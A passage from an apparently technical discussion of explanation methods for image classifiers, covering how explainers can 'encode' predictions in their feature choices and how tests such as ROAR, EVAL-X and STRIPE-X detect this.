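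Encoding can be less obvious than a one-pixel code. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give an example with three coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c = 1$, the correct label equals $a$ 90% of the time. If $c = 0$, it equals $b$ equally often. An explanation that reveals $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$ looks sensible but leaves out $c$. Someone who knows only that $a = 1$ should give the label 1 a probability of 70%. Someone who also knows that $a$ was the flip revealed can infer that $c = 1$ and raise this to 90%. Puli and colleagues define encoding as this extra information, which comes from the choice of features and not from their values.

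Existing tests can miss encoding. ROAR removes the selected features and retrains a model on the rest. In this example, the rest contains no information about the label, so the encoding explanation gets the best possible score. EVAL-X also scores it higher than any fixed choice of one feature. The average log-probability of the correct label is −0.44 for the encoding explanation, −0.61 for always revealing $a$, and −0.69 for always revealing $c$. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes, but no explanation limited to one feature can achieve that score here. They propose another test, STRIPE-X, and prove that it ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one.

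Hsia and colleagues, in contrast, report that two simple encoding schemes achieve optimal EVAL-X scores. The results probably differ because Hsia and colleagues considered accuracy and AUROC, while the proof concerns log-probabilities. An evaluation model can always predict the right class without assigning it the right probability.

FEX and AHA are safer than L2X because the target model is frozen and can't learn a code. They could still find masks whose shapes happen to push the classifier toward a class. Schinagl and colleagues note the related risk that the explainer might exploit the classifier's weaknesses through individual pixels, which is one reason AHA masks whole regions.

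FEX includes a term that makes a class's average score follow the classifier's probability for that class. Without it, the explainer gave similar maps for "golden retriever" and "Siamese cat" on a photograph of both, and the first score in the table above worsened from 0.322 to 0.390. The term makes the overall level of the scores depend on the prediction, which is not a serious problem because Shapley values also add up to the change in the model's output. But a bright map for the predicted class is therefore no evidence that the explainer found the right patches.

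Stalder and colleagues' explainer comes closer to being a second classifier. It is trained with the correct class labels to produce masks that help a frozen classifier recognize the objects in the image. In some cases the explainer gave the largest mask to a class that the classifier had not ranked first, and Stalder and colleagues suggest that it might have learned to detect those objects better than the classifier. If so, its masks would be misleading as explanations of the classifier. But in one image without a bottle, the explainer marked a region as "bottle", and the classifier had given that class a probability above 60%, which is evidence that the explainer follows the classifier.

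Regression on fixed labels removes the explainer's incentive to encode the prediction in its scores. The labels exist before the explainer does, no second network uses its output, and any departure from the average label increases the expected loss. Jethani and colleagues warn that an explainer trained to output a linear model for each input could encode the prediction in the coefficients. For the toy input (1, 1, 1), the scores (1.5, 0, 0) reproduce the output perfectly but explain nothing. Regression on Shapley values penalizes these scores, as does FastSHAP's loss, which also evaluates them on subsets such as features 2 and 3. Jethani and colleagues object to CXPlain because masked inputs differ from the model's training data, not because of encoding.

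The labels themselves can still lead to encoding if the user sees only the top features. Suppose a model gives the correct probabilities in the coin-flip example, and removing a coin means averaging over its two values. For $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and $c = 1$, the exact Shapley values are 0.3 for $a$, −0.1 for $b$ and 0.2 for $c$. The largest score always belongs to $a$ when $c = 1$ and to $b$ when $c = 0$, so showing only the top feature reproduces Puli and colleagues' encoding explanation. An explainer that predicted these Shapley values perfectly would do the same. Showing all three scores avoids the problem in this case because the user can see that $c$ mattered.
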